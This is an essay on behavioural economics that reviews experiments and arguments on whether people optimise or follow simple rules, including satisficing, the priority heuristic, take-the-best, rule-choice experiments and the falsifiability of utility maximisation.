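A stopping level does not by itself distinguish Simon's view from optimisation with search costs, because stopping at a fixed level may also be the best strategy. Suppose the best option a student has found so far is worth r dollars. Another option helps her only if it is worth more than r, and with amounts like those in the experiment, her expected gain from looking at it is about 4e<sup>−r/4</sup> dollars. She should keep looking as long as that gain is worth the effort to her. This comparison is the same whether five options are left or thirty, so her stopping level doesn't change as she searches.

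The students did stop at a higher level when the list was longer. In the ordinary version, they stopped at about $10.05 with ten short sums and $16.38 with forty. By the formula above, the first level is optimal if working out one more sum takes 32 cents' worth of effort, and the second if it takes only 7 cents' worth. The sums were equally hard in both lists, so the same student could hardly be optimising in both.

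The main version provides a second test. The longer a student searched, the more likely it was that the moment for payment had passed, so an optimiser would have lowered her standard as she searched. Caplin and colleagues inferred preferences from the students' stopping decisions, first assuming a fixed standard and then a falling one. Of the inferred preferences, 24 per cent were for the smaller amount with a fixed standard and 32 per cent with a falling one.

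Students set lower standards for longer sums, as an optimiser would, but Caplin and colleagues suggest that they were using a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many situations. Outside the laboratory, a shopper often doesn't know what is available, so she can learn something by looking longer in a larger shop. The students may have kept the habit of looking longer when there are more options, even though the experimenters had told them how the amounts were distributed.

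This is the most direct support for Simon's theory of search, but it comes from a task in which every option has an objective value that students must work out by arithmetic. Recording the search also changed it somewhat. Averaged over the six types of list, students missed the best option 34 per cent of the time in the ordinary version, 40 per cent with a two-minute limit, and 44 per cent in the main version, which recorded the search.

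Even a successful model of a heuristic may not describe how people actually think. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (2024) argues that some of these models have mechanisms too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. This objection applies less to a stopping level than to most mechanisms, since a stopping level requires only one comparison at a time. But the estimates show only that students stopped as if they had such a level.

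### Watching eyes and mouse clicks

Eye-tracking cameras can record which options a person looked at and rejected, which provisional choices do not show. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, used them while people chose quickly from sets of different sizes. They found that people were good at picking the best of the options they had seen. However, the options people looked at first were unrelated to value, and they looked at some parts of the display more often, which biased their choices. The way they stopped searching combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

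These findings suggest that much of what looks like poor choice happens because people haven't looked at all the options. Varian's approach would describe the choices well if the economist knew which options each person had seen, but less well if the budget set included everything on the shelf.

Researchers can also hide information behind boxes on a screen and record which ones a person opens, a method called Mouselab. In 2006, Xavier Gabaix, David Laibson and colleagues used such records to test a model in which people look only a little way ahead when deciding what to examine next. The model predicted the overall search pattern well.

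Asking people how they decided would be simpler, but researchers disagree about how well people know this. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s compared people's accounts of their choices with the calculations of an expected-value maximiser, so someone who correctly reported using a heuristic could seem not to know how she had decided.

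### Choosing to follow a rule

Halevy and Mayraz studied people's decision procedures without relying on participants' own descriptions of them. They let participants choose between deciding each case separately and designing a rule that would determine their choices.

The 324 participants were 198 American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and 126 people from the University of Melbourne's pool of volunteers, mostly students. Each faced 30 of the share-buying problems described earlier, in three sets of ten. Each person had the same number of companies in every problem, either two, three or six. The computer drew one of the 30 problems to determine payment.

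In one of the first two sets, a participant divided the budget herself, moving a slider for each company. In the other, she built a rule that the computer applied to all ten problems. She either chose how many companies to invest in or set a limit on their price relative to the cheapest. She also chose whether to buy equal numbers of shares in them or spend equal amounts on each, and could add a minimum holding in every company. She could see what the rule would buy in each problem before settling on it. For the last ten problems, she chose which of the two methods to use.

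Someone with a definite ranking of portfolios should normally prefer the sliders, because the rule builder could produce only some of the possible portfolios. But two-thirds of the participants chose the rule builder.

| Companies | Participants | Slider choices satisfied GARP exactly | Chose the rule for the last ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 78% | 68% |
| 3 | 107 | 58% | 64% |
| 6 | 105 | 50% | 70% |
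| All | 324 | 62% | 67% |

Of the online workers, 79 per cent chose the rule, compared with 49 per cent of the Melbourne group. Halevy and Mayraz suspect that the workers were more confident with unfamiliar software, since their median time on the rule tutorial was 4.7 minutes, compared with 6.2 for the Melbourne group. Confidence in using the rule builder was the strongest predictor of choosing the rule, so Halevy and Mayraz think the two-thirds figure may understate how many people prefer rules.

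### Laziness and difficulty

People might choose a rule only to save effort. Halevy and Mayraz tested this in several ways:

- If effort were the reason, more people should choose the rule when there are more companies. The median time for ten slider problems rose from 2 minutes 15 seconds with two companies to 3 minutes 5 seconds with six, while the rule took about a minute in both cases. The share choosing the rule did not rise significantly.
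- They made 180 participants design a new rule for the last set, so that nobody in this group could save time by reusing an old one. This made no clear difference.
- They gave 51 of the Melbourne participants the lower payments that online workers received. People with less to gain from careful choices should have chosen the rule more often, but these participants did not.
- A survey at the end was optional, and people in a hurry could skip it. The 19 who skipped some of the main questions were less likely to have chosen the rule (53 per cent) than those who answered them all (68 per cent).

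The difficulty of using the sliders does not seem to explain the result either. People who chose the rule rated their ability to use the sliders at 89 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for those who chose the sliders.

These checks make laziness an unlikely explanation for most of the rule choices, but they don't exclude it. Going from two companies to six added only 50 seconds to the slider task, so a dislike of effort would be hard to detect from that difference. The rule saved one or two minutes even with the fewest companies. A slightly worse portfolio also cost the online workers very little, since they earned an average of $4.13, including a fixed $3. A mild preference for convenience could therefore be enough to make them choose the rule.

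Some evidence suggests that difficulty does matter. Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, studied choices between gambles and between charities. They report that people make complex decisions by a different kind of process that is mentally simpler and easier to describe to someone else. Halevy and Mayraz may have found no such effect because most of their participants already wanted a rule when there were only two companies.

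### What choosing a rule reveals

Halevy and Mayraz disagree with Simon about why people use rules. Simon's house seller knows that she wants more money but cannot calculate how to get it. They argue that an investor may have no complete ranking of portfolios, in which case there is no best portfolio for her rule to approximate.

Halevy and Mayraz's main evidence is the rules that people chose. They count two of these rules, buying only the cheapest share and spending equal amounts on every company, as matching a simple utility function. Only 28 per cent of those who used a rule in the last set chose either one. Halevy and Mayraz conclude that the rules chosen by the other 72 per cent match no simple utility function.

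This count is very strict because it leaves out other rules that match a utility function. A further 17.5 per cent bought equal numbers of every share, which matches infinite risk aversion. About 9 per cent took a minimum holding in every company and put the rest in the cheapest, and another 9 per cent took a minimum holding and split the rest of their money equally among the companies. This last rule, for example, maximises the sum of the logarithms of the holdings above the minimum. Counting all of them, at least 63 per cent of the rules match some utility function. The remaining 37 per cent are rules for investing in only some of the companies, like the threshold rule that can violate GARP.

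The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people like to decide than about whether a utility function could describe their choices. The evidence about how they decide also has a weakness, because the rule builder may have suggested rules to people who had only a vague idea of what they wanted and might never have thought of a rule otherwise. All participants had to complete a nine-step tutorial on it, and it offered ready-made ideas such as spending equal amounts.

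Halevy and Mayraz can reply that people's rules fitted their slider choices. They added the portfolios from each person's first rule to her slider choices and measured how far her Afriat index fell. The less it fell, the more likely she was to choose the rule later. This suggests that the rule expressed what she was already doing. But the same pattern would appear if she had a definite ranking of portfolios and found a rule to match it.

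A rule may also serve a preference directly. In the first part, 55 per cent of participants chose a rule that guaranteed them some income whichever company won. Someone who cares most about not leaving with nothing can reasonably choose such a rule, and an economist could describe her as optimising over rules instead of portfolios. Halevy and Mayraz accept that their conclusion is itself an as-if one, since people who pick the rule choose as if they reasoned by rules but may have other motives.

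But choosing the sliders does not prove that someone maximises utility. She may have wanted a rule that the builder didn't offer, such as securing a fixed percentage of her budget and putting the rest in the cheapest share. Or she may have liked to stay in control.

People who pass a standard test of optimisation may still be following rules. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Geoffroy de Clippel and co-authors, who found that people whose choices were consistent with utility maximisation often used heuristics that mimic the features of a utility function. Several of the Berkeley participants described earlier may have done this.

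### Showing people their contradictions

People whose choices contradict each other may not accept the economist's standard of consistency, or they may accept it and have made a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to distinguish these cases. Their 110 participants were mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw six principles of choice, shown as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for gambles. For each principle, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose themselves. They then made 33 choices between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken these choices from earlier studies because people often violate the principles in them.

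Finally, a participant saw each case in which her choices had broken a principle she had selected. For example, she might have chosen a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but chosen the $6 gamble when the $7 one was not offered. She could drop the principle, change her choices, do both or do neither. Both her original and her revised decisions could determine her payment.

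| Principle | Selected it | Violations shown | Left as they were | Dropped the principle | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option she did not choose does not change her choice | 83% | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| She never takes a dominated gamble | 90% | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| If she takes A over B and B over C, she takes A over C | 83% | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse her choice | 83% | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
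| Replacing a part that two gambles share does not reverse her choice | 82% | 22 | 41% | 0 | 55% |
| She makes the same choice when it comes up again | 85% | 52 | 13% | 0 | 79% |
| All six | about 85% | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |

Participants who selected a principle were no better at following it than those who preferred to choose for themselves. They broke it in 30 per cent of cases and the others in 24 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But when participants resolved a contradiction between a principle and their choices, they usually kept the principle and changed the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret these changes as corrections of mistakes, and conclude that a principle can be a good guide to what people want even when it describes their behaviour badly.

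The participants may have been trying to please the experimenters, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, such as taking C over A after preferring A to B and B to C. On average, only 11 per cent of participants selected each of these, so people did not agree to just any principle. When those who had selected one made choices that conflicted with it, they dropped the principle in 35 per cent of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent.

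The result for the third principle, transitivity, matters most for optimisation because a utility function can't fit choices that go in a circle. Participants corrected two-thirds of their violations of transitivity and rejected the principle in only 5 per cent of cases. This is encouraging for using utility functions to advise people, though there were only 41 violations.

Dominance was the most popular principle, but people corrected fewer than a third of their violations of it. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether the participants had reasons for their choices or found it hard to see why one gamble was better. So the students in Dembo and colleagues' three-account experiment, who often chose dominated gambles, might not have changed their minds if someone had pointed out the dominance.

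Participants may have left many violations unresolved because they were tired. They left 31 per cent unresolved at the first opportunity to revise a given principle and 40 per cent at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, the share left unresolved rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of the experiment online with 500 people, using only the independence axiom, the principle about mixing gambles that Allais disputed. Three-quarters selected the axiom and a quarter selected its opposite. When their choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 24 per cent. The figures for its opposite were almost the same, at 31 and 22 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants may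 have paid less attention. But if people revise their choices to fit the opposite of the axiom as readily as the axiom itself, their revisions are weak evidence that they were correcting mistakes.

The online participants also took a short test of whether they check their first answer to a tricky question. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36 against 17 per cent). Those with above-average scores were about as likely to drop it (30 per cent) as to change their choices (27 per cent). If independence were a standard that people recognise on reflection, the more reflective participants should return to it more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention another possibility, that some people rely on a principle when a choice is hard, in which case the axiom serves as a simple rule.

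## Whether simple rules or utility models predict choices better

Psychologists have compared simple rules with utility models by using both to predict the same choices. The best-known comparisons involve the priority heuristic, which compares two gambles on their minimum winnings, then on the chances of getting the minimum, then on their largest prizes. Brandstätter and colleagues tested it on 260 problems from four earlier studies, counting a prediction as correct if it matched the choice of most participants.

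The main rival was cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Like expected utility, it weights the value of each prize and adds up the results. But it assumes that losses hurt more than equal gains please, and that people give small chances too much weight. Five adjustable parameters set the strength of these effects. These contests did not include plain expected utility, because all the rivals of this type were theories that psychologists had developed to fix it.

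| Problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, parameters from other experiments | Prospect theory, parameters fitted to the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 simple problems | 100% | 64% | – |
| 90 pairs of gambles with five prizes | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| 56 gambles against a sure amount | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| 100 randomly generated pairs | 85% | 82% | 99% |
| All 260 | 87% | 77% | – |

Two other modified versions of expected utility correctly predicted choices in 79 and 69 per cent of the 260 problems. Most older rules of thumb did no better than guessing. For example, the rule of always taking the gamble with the better worst outcome was right 49 per cent of the time.

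### Fitting and forecasting

The priority heuristic scores higher than the third column of the table, but only equals or falls below the fourth. The two columns differ partly because of overfitting. People's choices reflect their tastes but also accidents, such as misreading a number. A model with adjustable parameters can fit the accidents too, and these do not recur in the next experiment. On the random gambles, prospect theory matched 99 of the 100 majority choices when its parameters were fitted to those same choices, but an average of 82 per cent when they came from elsewhere.

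Statisticians divide forecasting error into bias, which arises when a model is too rigid to match the real pattern, and variance, which arises when its estimates depend too much on the sample. The priority heuristic has no parameters to estimate, so it has no variance, but it may have a lot of bias.

Using parameters from other experiments is a harsh test of a flexible theory, though, because the people and gambles were different. Estimates from one earlier experiment implied that doubling a prize makes it 1.26 times as valuable, while estimates from another implied 1.84 times. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the groups.

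A fairer test estimates the parameters from a person's own choices and then forecasts her later ones. Glöckner and Pachur (2012) did this in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, using two sessions a week apart. People's parameters were correlated between sessions. Prospect theory predicted choices better with these individual parameters than with fixed ones, and better than expected value or the heuristics did. This suggests that people differ in lasting ways, and that a rule which predicts the same choice for everyone loses more accuracy by ignoring those differences than a flexible model loses by overfitting.

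Counting majority choices hides a theory's errors about individuals. If 60 per cent of people take the first gamble in every problem, a theory that always predicts the first gamble gets a perfect score but mispredicts 40 per cent of choices. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*, set out three minimum criteria for testing heuristics: compare them with rival models, test them on individuals, and test whether people choose among them to suit the situation. The contests over the 260 problems met only the first criterion.

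### How the choice of problems affects the score

One of the random problems offered a choice between a 74 per cent chance of winning 88 points and an 86 per cent chance of winning 19. The priority heuristic predicts the second gamble, because its chance of winning nothing is 12 percentage points lower. Most people took the first, which pays about four times as much on average.

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the limits of their rule on another 450 problems. In the quarter where the two gambles had the most similar average payoffs, the rule beat every rival by at least 16 percentage points. In the quarter where the averages differed most, by a factor of nearly six, it was right only slightly more than half the time. Once one average was about twice the other, the utility-based theories did better, and picking the gamble with the higher average predicted choices almost as well as the best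 of them.

In three of the four original sets, the two gambles always had equal or similar averages, which favoured the rule. However, Brandstätter and colleagues did not design those problems, and psychologists had created several of the sets to support the rival theories. *One-reason decision making in risky choice*, a critical study of the rule, notes that the rule's stated limits exclude more than half of all randomly generated pairs of gambles, but that it may still describe how people decide in the remaining cases.

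Brandstätter and colleagues also tested whether people follow the steps of the rule by timing the choices of 121 students. If people do, they should take longer when the rule needs three comparisons than when it needs one. With two-prize gambles, the median time was 10.1 seconds for three comparisons and 9.3 seconds for one. This fits the rule, but a model in which close decisions take longer could also predict it. Johnson (2008) found in *Process Models Deserve Process Data* that the rule could not account for how often people looked back and forth between a prize and its probability.

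### Gambles designed to defeat the rule

As Birnbaum (2008) recounts in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, the rule matched fewer than half of the majority choices in several of his earlier experiments. Its inventors replied that some of those gambles had unequal averages, that in some pairs one gamble was plainly better, and that others had matching probabilities. They thought people used other rules in such cases. Birnbaum therefore designed gambles without any of these features and gave them to 167 students. One pair of choices was:

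| | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Priority heuristic predicts | Estimated share who preferred the riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 60% chance of $92, 10% of $90, 30% of $7 | 80% chance of $66, 10% of $8, 10% of $7 | Safer | 90% |
| Second choice | 70% chance of $92, 20% of $8, 10% of $7 | 70% chance of $66, 10% of $63, 20% of $7 | Riskier | 34% |

Across these four pairs, the priority heuristic predicted the majority preference in only one of the eight choices, where people split 52 to 48. Prospect theory, with its usual parameters, predicted five correctly, and Birnbaum's own model, which had got 69 per cent of the 260 problems right, predicted seven.

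The results are also hard for most utility theories to explain. The riskier gamble is slightly better in the second choice than in the first, because one prize rises from $90 to $92 and another from $7 to $8. The safer gamble is slightly worse. Under these theories, anyone who takes the riskier gamble in the first choice should therefore take it in the second too. Birnbaum estimated that 62 per cent of the students truly preferred the riskier gamble in the first choice and the safer one in the second. In the other three pairs, the figure was between 36 and 44 per cent. Prospect theory cannot fit this pattern with any parameters, and neither can any utility function that ranks dominating gambles higher.

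Birnbaum's explanation is that an outcome counts for more when the description splits it in two. The riskier gamble lists two large prizes in the first choice, and the safer one lists two fairly large prizes in the second. His model allows for this effect, so it can also predict that people will choose dominated gambles.

In another test, the riskier gamble paid $100 or $5 and the safer one paid $50 or $20, with the same chance of the larger prize in both. The priority heuristic always predicts the safer gamble, because its minimum is $15 higher. But only an estimated 24 per cent of students preferred the safer gamble when the chance of the larger prize was 90 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. The students were weighing prizes against chances, contrary to the heuristic.

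The rule also predicts that some people will choose in circles, as in the earlier example with three gambles. In Tversky's 1969 data on five similar gambles, the average choices formed a circle. Participants usually preferred the larger prize when two gambles had nearly equal chances, but only 37 per cent preferred the gamble with the largest prize to the one with the best chance of winning. Birnbaum (2010) looked for circles predicted by a rule of this type and did not find them.

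### Rules chosen after the fact

In *Postscript*, a 2008 reply to Johnson and to Birnbaum's earlier criticism, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued that Birnbaum misunderstood their theory. They think the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of specialised rules, each suited to a limited range of problems. On their account, people first look for an option that is better in one respect without being clearly worse in another, and use the priority heuristic only if there isn't one. They therefore expect the heuristic to fail on some problems. They also pointed out that theories such as Birnbaum's allow an enormous number of parameter combinations, and that their supporters rarely say in advance which combination applies when.

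This is a reasonable defence if one can say beforehand which rule people will use. Otherwise a psychologist can explain any failure by naming another rule. Brandstätter and colleagues accepted that the conditions for each rule still had to be specified. Birnbaum found that adding the step of looking for a clearly better option did not change the predictions for his new gambles. He concluded that the toolbox approach "cannot in principle be refuted", although particular rules can be.

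A set of rules can overfit even if none of them has adjustable parameters, because the researcher can still choose which rule to apply to each problem. If two rules always make opposite predictions about a choice between two options, a researcher who picks the rule after seeing each choice can match every choice without having predicted any of them.

Seror found that people used the equivalent of about 1.8 rules each, but this measure can never exceed 2, because the left-only and right-only rules can together explain any choices. Since the average is close to the maximum, the comparison with random switching is better evidence that people rely on a few rules. Comparing the most likely prize of each gamble was the rule that simplified the explanations most. However, Seror's method describes past choices and does not show that the same rules would predict future ones.

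### When people take the best clue

Take-the-best is the rule of deciding by the most reliable clue that distinguishes two options. In simulations, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) found that it identified the larger of two cities about as accurately as methods that used all the clues. But a simulation can't show whether people use the rule, as Newell and Shanks point out in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003).

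In a 2000 study by Arndt Bröder, participants played a game in which they predicted which of two fictional companies' shares would earn more. They could buy up to four clues about the companies, such as whether each was well established. When clues were expensive, about 65 per cent of participants decided as take-the-best would. When clues were cheap or free, only about 15 per cent did. Bröder had made the rule easy to follow by telling participants how reliable the clues were and making them buy the most reliable ones first, yet about a third did not follow it even when clues were expensive.

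Newell and Shanks let participants buy clues in any order, and in some conditions participants had to learn from experience which clues were reliable. In three experiments, people followed take-the-best more often when clues were expensive, when they knew how reliable each clue was, and when the clues determined the answer with certainty. But many kept buying clues after finding one that distinguished the companies, which the rule forbids.

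Those extra purchases were usually a mistake by the standards of optimisation as well. In the first experiment, the four clues were right 80, 75, 70 and 69 per cent of the time when they distinguished the companies, and each cost 1p. If a participant had bought the best clue and it favoured one company, knowing all the others would raise her chance of being right by only about 3 percentage points. With a 10p prize, that is worth about 0.3p, so she should stop. For the group with a 5p prize, even the best clue was worth less than its price, and they would have earned most by guessing. Experiments like this test whether people search too much, but they can't distinguish take-the-best from optimising when both imply stopping at the same point.

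In later experiments, Bröder varied the rewards so that extra clues were sometimes worth buying. Participants used take-the-best more often when ignoring clues earned them more, which suggests that people adapt their rule to the situation. But when he and a colleague changed the rewards partway through, most participants kept the rule they had started with.

Time pressure has a similar effect to cost. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (2022) reports that people classifying items by three features relied mainly on one when they had little time, and gave more weight to the other two when they had longer. Pachur (2022) found that people more often used a rule that ignores some information when the options had more features to compare. So people do use rules like take-the-best, but mostly when using more information is slow or expensive.

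### Large datasets and machine learning

Tests comparing the priority heuristic with other models used a few hundred problems at most, so the choice of problems could determine which model predicted best. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study with nearly 10,000 problems. They trained neural networks, flexible models that learn patterns from data, to predict how often people chose each gamble. They restricted some networks to the form of an existing theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory, and let others learn almost any pattern.

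A flexible model is much less likely to overfit with so many problems. Peterson and colleagues found that existing theories left considerable room for improvement, and they proposed a model with two ways of valuing prizes and two ways of weighting probabilities. A network takes both gambles as input and determines the mix of these methods, so the evaluation varies from problem to problem.

This gives some support to both sides. People seem to evaluate different problems differently, as the toolbox approach suggests, but the model still multiplies values by weights, which the priority heuristic does not do. The model is also not a utility function in Varian's sense, because the value of a gamble depends on the gamble beside it, which allows choices that contradict each other. The network learns from one set of problems how to treat new ones, so its creators do not have to pick a rule after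 seeing which choices people made.

Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported in 2025 that a psychological theory can still help predict choices when there is plenty of data. Their theory assumes that people start from a gamble's average payoff and adjust it after imagining a few possible outcomes in several simple, sometimes biased ways. It is neither a single heuristic nor a standard utility model. A machine-learning program given the theory's predictions and components won a forecasting competition and predicted choices in large datasets better than neural networks and dozens of existing behavioural models.

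All these models predict choices between gambles whose prizes and probabilities are displayed on a screen. Their results do not show which approach would better predict a household's purchases, since the economist doesn't know which options the shopper considered.

### A rule that works and a rule that people use

Dividing savings equally among the available funds is a simple rule. A utility model of investing estimates each fund's average return, how much the returns vary, and how closely they move together, then calculates the mixture with the best balance of return and risk. If the estimates were correct, this mixture would be at least as good as equal division by the investor's own standard.

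But the estimates of average returns are poor. Suppose one fund returns 8 per cent a year on average and another 6 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the funds move independently, the worse one will have the better record over ten years about 41 per cent of the time. A saver would need about 800 years of records to estimate the difference with a standard error of one percentage point. If she relies on ten years of records, her calculation may put most of her money into a fund that was only lucky.

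In the best-known comparison, published in 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 optimising methods on seven sets of financial data. None consistently did better than dividing money equally among the assets. They estimated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Equal division doesn't use past data, so it has no estimation variance, and its bias is often a smaller problem than the estimation error of the optimising methods.

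Gigerenzer and others call a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it. Equal division suits an investor choosing among many funds with short records and unpredictable returns. It suits her less well if one fund charges fees of 3 per cent and the others charge almost nothing, because the fees are certain. Take-the-best works well when one clue is much more reliable than the rest, or when there is too little data to estimate how to combine them.

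To find out whether savers divide their money equally, one has to look at their accounts. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 2001 that some employees in American pension plans spread their contributions evenly over the funds on offer, and that people offered more share funds held more shares. In Halevy and Mayraz's experiment, only a minority of those who chose a rule spent equal amounts on every company. But the odds and prices there were known, so participants had nothing to estimate and the main argument for equal division did not apply.

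The rule of dividing savings equally among the available funds can also be popular for reasons unrelated to its performance. An employee whose plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund puts 90 per cent of her money in shares if she follows it, and a colleague whose plan offers the reverse puts in 10 per cent. If they have the same tastes, the rule can't be the best choice for both of them unless they are indifferent between very different levels of risk.

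## What passing or failing the test can prove

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued that no choice could count against optimisation, contrary to the assumption behind every test described so far. He stated the hypothesis as "for all decision makers there is something they maximize". Nobody can confirm this by observation, because there are always more decision makers to check. He argued that nobody can refute it either, because a person might be maximising any of infinitely many things, and nobody can rule out all of them.

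Everyday explanations of behaviour can often fit whatever a person does. If a woman gives $100 to charity, an economist can say that giving made her feel better than keeping the money would have. If she keeps it, he can say that she preferred to. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) call this "heads I win, tails you lose" in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*.

Varian writes in his undergraduate textbook that people try to choose the best consumption they can afford, and calls this "almost tautological". In *Intermediate microeconomics introduction*, a critical commentary on the book, Zaman objects that the principle has two meanings. It may mean only that people pursue goals, which is hard to deny, or that they maximise a utility function that depends only on their own consumption, which could easily be false. Zaman accuses economists of defending the first meaning and then applying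 the second.

### One goal for many choices

The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin replied to Boland in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986). Some claims that something exists indeed cannot be refuted. If a chemist claims that every metal has an acid that dissolves it, trying a thousand acids on a metal without success does not prove that the next one will fail.

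Other claims of this kind are easy to refute. Mongin borrows Simon's example of a theory that, for some number k, y always equals k times x. There are infinitely many numbers to try, but two observations can rule them all out. If y is 2 when x is 1 and 5 when x is 2, the first observation requires k to be 2 and the second requires it to be 2.5.

If a shopper's strict preferences form a loop, no utility function can represent them, including ones nobody has thought of.

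Mongin also shows that if k can differ between observations, some k makes y equal k times x in any observation where x is not zero. Allowing a shopper a new utility function for every purchase is the same kind of change. So Boland is right only when what people maximise can change from one choice to the next, whereas GARP assumes that it stays the same.

Boland later answered his critics by saying that he was writing about how economists use the maximisation hypothesis. When one utility function fails, a defender of the hypothesis can always propose another, and Boland thought the real question was whether anything could defeat this strategy. Afriat's theorem defeats it for a fixed list of bundles and prices. If the list violates GARP, no utility function fits it except odd ones, such as one that gives every bundle the same utility, so the defender would have to change the list instead.

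### What counts as the same option

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, argue that a defender can always do this. They agree with Mongin that Boland's logic fails, and offer their own counterexample, the claim that every baby breathes in at least one pollutant that makes people completely bald by age 25. One 26-year-old with hair refutes this claim, even though there may be endless pollutants to investigate.

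Their own reason for thinking optimisation irrefutable is that an observer cannot tell what a person takes her options to be. They imagine a man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot days, although both are always available. An observer who ignores the weather sees him choose stew over salad one day and salad over stew another, which no strict ranking of the two dishes allows. But if stew on a cold day and stew on a hot day are different options, and likewise for salad, a single ranking of the four options fits all his choices.

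Someone may fail the test because she does not optimise or because the economist has described her options wrongly, for instance by omitting one of the countless features of a meal that might matter to her. Her choices alone do not show which explanation is right. Passing is no more conclusive, because a shopper's choices may look consistent when the economist treats all coffee as one good, even if her choices between two brands contradict each other.

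Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that purchase records alone can neither refute nor confirm the hypothesis. To do either, an experimenter would have to control every conceivable feature of the situation, which they doubt is possible.

When someone's choices fail the test, an economist can blame the description of the options instead of the theory. Every science faces this difficulty. If a planet turns up in the wrong place, an astronomer can blame the telescope. Scientists usually deal with this by checking the telescope, and an economist can likewise check the description. Suppose a man's choices of meals contradict each other, and the proposed explanation is the weather. If that is right, a thermometer should predict his meals, and his choices on cold days should be consistent with each other. Describing each meal by its date would also remove the contradiction, but it would predict nothing,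 because no date comes twice.

By this argument, a failed test is inconclusive but still informative. How much we learn from it depends on how plausible the other descriptions are. The rice-and-beans shopper may well have had guests in January. The students who took dominated gambles in the three-account experiment are harder to excuse, because they chose among sums of money with known chances in a single session. To excuse them, we would have to suppose that they cared which account paid them.

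Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that economists do not expect consistent choices when people's results depend on each other's actions. Suppose a shop gains the option of opening at night. Its rival may change its plans in response, and a different one of the shop's old options may then become best, even if the shop never opens at night. If the shop switches to that option, its choices violate the weak axiom although it is doing as well as it can. The consistency tests are meant for someone like a supermarket customer, whose purchases do not provoke a reaction.

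### Choices that depend on the menu

Even a person who acts alone may reasonably choose differently when an option she does not want is added. The economist Amartya Sen based a general objection to consistency tests on this. In his best-known example, a party guest is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He takes a pear, although he would have taken an apple if there had been two. He has revealed a preference for pears over apples and for apples over pears, but he left the last apple only out of politeness.

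In another of Sen's examples, a man invites a woman he has just met for coffee, and she would rather go than return home. When he adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, she goes home, because she has learned something about him from the extra option. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a similar example in 1957. A customer orders fish when the menu offers only fish and steak. When he hears that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and fried snails, he switches to steak, because he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak and thinks only good restaurants serve frog's legs.

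Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can decide whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or manners.

Making the whole menu part of each option could answer Sen, because "an apple from a tray with one apple" and "an apple from a tray with two" would then be different things, and the guest would not contradict himself. But *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) shows that no choices could then be inconsistent, because no option would ever appear on two menus.

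Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose treating the same fruit from two trays as different options only when the difference matters by the guest's own standard. For a polite guest, the last apple differs from one of several, but one of two apples is the same as one of five. If he takes an apple from a tray with two apples and three pears, and a pear from a tray with five apples and three pears, he fails the test. The test keeps some of its power this way, but the economist has to know the guest's manners before deciding which trays to treat alike. They therefore think their method supports Sen's point instead of answering it.

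A shopper can infer quality from prices, as the diner did from the frog's legs on the menu. Someone who judges wine by its price may think better of a bottle at $20 than of the same bottle at $10, so she can violate GARP while buying exactly what she wants. Her choices could pass if the same wine at different prices counted as different goods, but if every good were treated this way, almost anyone's choices would pass.

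### Counting the cost of thinking

Another way to defend optimisation is to count thinking as a cost, as economists do when they treat satisficing as optimal search. Simon objected that the costs and savings are themselves hard to estimate.

Suppose a shopper needs three hours to compare 40 insurance policies and values her time at $15 an hour. Comparing them is worthwhile if she expects to save more than $45. She could first spend half an hour, worth $7.50, looking at a few policies to estimate the saving. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the sample is to change her mind and how much she would then gain. Working this out takes time too, so she must also decide whether to do that, and so on without end. If she stops the regress by following a habit, such as always looking at three policies, a simple rule determines how much she thinks.

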